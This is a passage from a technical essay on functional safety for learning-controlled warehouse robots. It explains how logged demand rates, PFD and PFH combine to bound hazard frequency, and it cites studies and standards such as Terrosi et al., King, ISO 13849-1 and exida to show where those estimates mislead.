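The invented fleet's force limit suits this calculation because it seldom acts. The force limit's empty log gave an upper bound of 1.75 demands per robot per year. Suppose the force limit has one dangerous failure per million motion hours and a technician tests it once a year, so its PFD is about 0.003. The hazard frequency is then at most 0.005 per robot per year, or about one unanswered demand in ten years across the fleet.

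### Which premises the log supports

The log supports the first premise once the operator has applied the counting rule and allowed for takeovers and missed demands. For the force limit, this support also depends on the third premise, because a failed force limit would also leave an empty log.

The log partly supports the second premise. If the rate stayed steady through the month and the shifts will keep the same mix, the operator has some reason to expect a similar rate next month. But the log can't show that next month will bring no new stock, staff or policy version. Zhao and colleagues cite a statistical study in which the accident rate of self-driving cars seemed constant over time, yet they don't think that is enough to justify assuming a constant rate.

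The activation log provides no evidence for the third premise, because it contains only the demands that the function responded to. The evidence has to come from the certificate, proof tests and a second record such as the camera review. The certificate's PFD, as the standards calculate it, is an average over time, while the premise is about a share of demands. The two differ if demands tend to arise when the function is most likely to fail.

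Suppose the warehouse air is dusty a tenth of the time. Dust on the robots' cameras makes the policy cause demands at five times the usual rate, and dust on the scanners makes them ten times as likely to fail. The scanners' probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then 1.9 times its clean-air value when averaged over time, but 4.2 times when averaged over demands, because more than a third of the demands occur in dusty air. Multiplying the average demand rate by the time-averaged PFD would therefore give less than half the true hazard frequency.

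If the bound on D and a separate bound on PFD each have 95% confidence, the confidence in their product could be as low as 90%. Neither figure accounts for uncertainty about the second premise.

### Fewer demands, but harder ones

The main objection to the third premise is that a new policy can produce demands that the safety function handles less well. The PFD depends on the mix of demands as well as on the function, so a value measured under one policy may be wrong under the next.

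Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive a car and saved five versions during training. A separate monitor, which used a laser sensor and no machine learning, could trigger emergency braking. Each version drove 2,400 test trips without the monitor, and each trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same actions with the monitor connected and let it brake during the last two seconds before each crash.

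They called the share of crashes that the monitor prevented its coverage. If a demand is a situation that would end in a crash without the monitor, then one minus the coverage plays the part of PFD. In the lightest traffic, the second and fifth versions compared as follows:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
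| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

Extra training cut the demands by 42%, but crashes with the monitor on rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre, averaged over four levels of traffic. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, and a larger share of the remaining situations were too hard for the monitor. An analyst who combined the fifth version's demand rate with the coverage measured on the second version would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, which is 39% too low.

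The simulated car was very immature, and even the fifth version crashed every few kilometres without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues offer the numbers as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles. Unlike a real monitor, theirs could prevent crashes but never cause one by braking too hard. They conclude that developers have to test the learned component and the monitor together after every change, which takes far more work than testing each alone.

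An operator can partly repair the argument by splitting the demands into kinds and estimating a failure share for each:

hazard frequency ≤ D₁p₁ + D₂p₂ + ...

Here D₁ is the bound on the rate of the first kind of demand, and p₁ is the largest share of those demands that the function fails to answer. In the earlier example, version B halves the ordinary demands but not those with overhanging loads. Total demands fall by 46%, but missed demands, calculated from the sum, fall by only about 5%, from 5.9 to 5.6 a month.

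Splitting demands by kind leaves fewer of each, so each bound is looser relative to its estimate. It also raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong. The sum omits kinds of demand that nobody has seen yet, and a retrained policy is likely to produce some.

### Why the rate can seem irrelevant

The force limit acts rarely enough for the product to be useful. The fleet's scanners act more often, and for them the choice between PFD and PFH makes a large difference. A September 2025 white paper by Lundteigen and colleagues, of the Norwegian university NTNU and the research institute SINTEF, illustrates this with a flare example in which a mechanical element should open at a slightly higher pressure if the safety function fails to open the flare valve.

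With a fixed limit on how often both may fail, the rise from 2 to 20 demands a year cuts the permitted PFD from 0.005 to 0.0005, but the permitted PFH stays at 0.01 a year, or about one dangerous failure per million hours.

The stricter PFD also requires more testing. With Lundteigen and colleagues' illustrative failure rates, the function would need a test every 2,439 hours at 2 demands a year and every 244 hours, or about 36 times a year, at 20. They consider testing that often unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear the equipment. They include 20 demands a year only to show the effect, since the system they describe has between 2 and 5.

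Real plants can have that many demands. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, describes an oil and gas project whose operators expected about 22 demands a year on a similar function. A calculation based on PFD gave a target of 0.0023 (SIL 2), while one based on the function's failure rate gave a target of 5.7 dangerous failures per million hours (SIL 1). The SIL 2 function would have cost more to design, install and maintain, and King thought the plant didn't need it. For high demand, he advises disregarding how often demands arise and starting the analysis from the failure of the function.

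This advice is a serious objection to counting demands on the fleet's scanners. The scanners had 480 demands in 10,000 hours, or about 420 per robot-year of motion (8,760 hours). That is far into high-demand mode, where PFH is the usual measure. If the hazard frequency hardly depends on the demand rate, it is not clear why an operator should spend weeks sorting log entries to estimate that rate.

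King gives a formula for a function with a single channel that covers both ends of the range:

hazard frequency = λ (1 − e^(−DT/2))

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between proof tests. The formula gives nearly the same result as D × PFD when demands are rare and levels off at λ when they are frequent. The table applies the formula to a function with one dangerous failure per million motion hours, one test a year and 5,840 motion hours a year. All figures are per robot per year.

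| Demands | D × PFD | King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 1.75 (upper bound for the force limit) | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 280 (estimate for the scanner) | 0.8 | 0.006 |

The hazard frequency rises about twelvefold from the first row to the second, so the demand rate matters a great deal for the force limit. In the last row, doubling the demands would not change the hazard frequency.

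The levelling-off depends on two conditions that a warehouse may not meet. One is that the first missed demand exposes the fault. If nobody notices the failure until the next test, the 0.8 in the middle column applies instead. That figure would be much lower with the fleet's three tests a month, but it would still grow with the demand rate.

The other condition is that the function misses demands only because it has failed. But the fleet's scanners were probably working as built when they missed most of the estimated 6.6 policy demands, and PFH doesn't include such misses. Their frequency rises in proportion to the demand rate in every demand mode, so the demand rate still strongly affects this fleet's hazard frequency.

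### Other uses of the rate

Designers rely on a demand rate even when they work with PFH. The machinery standard now requires a written specification of each safety function that includes its demand rate, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by Germany's statutory accident insurers. The operator can check the specified rate against a log.

Activation counts can be used to check assumptions about wear. Nix (2023), in *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you*, notes that engineers can calculate a component's mean time to dangerous failure from its lifetime in cycles. The usual method takes the number of cycles by which a tenth of the components have failed dangerously and divides it by a tenth of the cycles per year. Each of the fleet's robots makes about 720 protective stops a year. If a tenth of their brakes have failed dangerously by 5,000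 stops, the mean time to dangerous failure is 69 years. A designer who had assumed 100 stops a year would have expected 500 years. This calculation needs raw activations rather than demands, because a stop caused by dust wears the brake just as much.

The demand rate also sets a minimum test rate for ISO 13849-1 Category 2 functions, in which a single channel performs the function and a separate channel tests it for faults. The 2023 edition requires either that tests be at least 100 times as frequent as demands, or that a test run immediately when a demand arises and prevent the hazard. An annex describes an exceptional case with a ratio of 25. In the earlier edition, the requirement applied only to a simplified method of estimating reliability, but DGUV reports that it now applies to Category 2 in general.

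The ratio is needed because a fault is dangerous only if a demand arises before the next test. On average, the next test comes half a test interval after a fault occurs, so the chance of a demand before then is about 0.5% with 100 tests per demand and about 2% with 25. Tests do not find every fault, and the standard allows a test channel that detects only 60% of dangerous failures.

If the invented fleet's force limit were a Category 2 function, its bound of 0.3 demands per 1,000 hours would require a test every 33 motion hours, or about every two days. A technician could do that by pressing the arm against a gauge. The scanners' bound of 52 per 1,000 hours would require a test every 11 or 12 minutes, which would have to be automatic. If a retrained policy doubled the demands on either function, the old test schedule might no longer comply, even though the safety hardware had not changed.

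For rarely used functions, the rate also helps determine which rules apply. ISO 13849-1 covers only functions with more than one demand a year and refers designers to IEC 61508 for the rest. In process plants, as Lundteigen and colleagues point out, IEC 61511 requires a SIL 2 function to tolerate one hardware fault in high-demand mode but not in low-demand mode. The force limit's bound of 1.75 demands a year is consistent with either mode, so a cautious designer would have to plan for the stricter high-demand requirement until the log is longer.

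The demand rate can also give early warning that a new policy version is worse than the last. If the new version drives at people twice as often, the PFH calculation stays the same. Injury reports would eventually show the change, but the invented fleet has only about one contact every seven months. The running score described earlier would raise an alarm within days of a doubling.

### Comparing the assumed rate with the observed one

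exida, a functional safety certifier and consultancy, explains in *Are your SIS Performance Assumptions Realistic?* that IEC 61511 requires users in process plants to compare the actual performance of their safety functions, including demand rates, periodically with what the designers assumed. It lists three practical difficulties: finding the true operating hours, collecting a large enough sample, and keeping data from different environments or technologies apart. It recommends a written document that sets how staff record data and who is responsible for it. IEC 61511 does not apply to a warehouse, but a robot operator faces the same problems, and the counting rule and the record of scanner settings serve much the same purpose as that document.

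Suppose the designers of the invented fleet assumed 20 demands per 1,000 hours on the scanners. The operator can show that the real rate is higher by using a lower confidence bound. For 480 demands, this is about 44 per 1,000 hours at 95%, so the assumption was clearly too low. If the designers had assumed 100, the upper bound of 52 would have confirmed that the design had margin, as long as few demands were missing from the log.

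The third outcome is an inconclusive log, which is likely when the assumed rate is very low. Suppose the designers assumed one force-limit demand per robot in ten years. An empty log over 1.7 robot-years would be expected at that rate, but it is also compatible with a rate 17 times as high. A single stop would be only mild evidence against the assumed rate, because about 16% of such months would have at least one stop even if the rate were correct. Two independent stops would be strong evidence against it, because the probability of two or more would be only about 1.3%.

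Assuming too low a demand rate can cause harm. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* warns that process plants cannot check the predicted rate before operation begins. If the actual rate is higher, hazardous events can occur at nearly ten times the tolerable rate, even though the safety function meets its nominal design criteria. exida recommends setting a minimum for the assumed rate, such as one demand in ten years, based on what operators could verify statistically.

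The rule of three supports such a floor. To show with 95% confidence that demands come no more than once in ten years, a plant with one such function needs 30 years without a demand. To show that they come no more than once in a hundred years, it would need 300 years, longer than any plant will run. A fleet of 20 warehouse robots can accumulate 30 robot-years in about a year and a half, provided that the operator can treat the robots as alike and doesn't replace the policy in the meantime.

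A floor can also lead to overdesign. If the true rate were one demand in a hundred years, designing for one in ten years would make the permitted PFD ten times lower than necessary. The floor still seems reasonable for a learned policy, although a certifier and consultancy may gain from stricter requirements. Engineers can usually explain why a pressure valve should seldom have to open, but they have much less evidence for predicting how often a new policy will push too hard.

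### Two mistaken inferences

A robot with a low demand rate can still be dangerous, and one with a high rate can be safe, so even a perfectly accurate count does not directly measure safety.

Suppose a version C of the invented fleet's policy causes 30 policy demands in 10,000 hours, less than half as many as version A. The scanners catch the 15 that involve ordinary objects and miss the 15 that involve raised forks and other overhanging loads. The log therefore shows 15 policy demands, down three quarters from version A's 60. But the robots now drive on through 15 demands a month, compared with about 7 before, so an operator who released version C because of its log would have roughly doubled the number of unanswered demands.

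A low rate can mislead even if the scanners catch everything, because it counts every demand equally. Ten approaches at full speed towards a worker's back may be worse than sixty at walking pace. The rate also leaves out dangers that no safety function covers, so a policy that learned to drive more gently but swing its arm more wildly could reduce every demand rate in the log and still hurt more people. Falling disengagement rates have a similar weakness as evidence about the safety of self-driving cars.

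A high demand rate can also occur where the danger to people is close to zero. Suppose the operator moves version A to a night-time store where the aisles are barely wider than the robots and a locked gate keeps people out. Shelf uprights repeatedly enter the protective fields as the robots pass at 0.3 metres per second, and the log records 600 policy demands a month, ten times the old count. All of them are real demands under the counting rule. If the scanners missed one in a hundred, robots would slowly approach steel posts six times a month and might sometimes scratch the paint.

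The 600 stops would still be worth investigating, because they slow the work, wear the brakes, and could become dangerous if somebody opens the gate. They might also be a sign that the policy steers badly in tight spaces. But comparing the two sites, or two versions, is informative about danger only if the demands are similar in kind, speed and what the robot was approaching. The operator can check this by recording all three with every demand, and can then compare rates within groups of similar demands.
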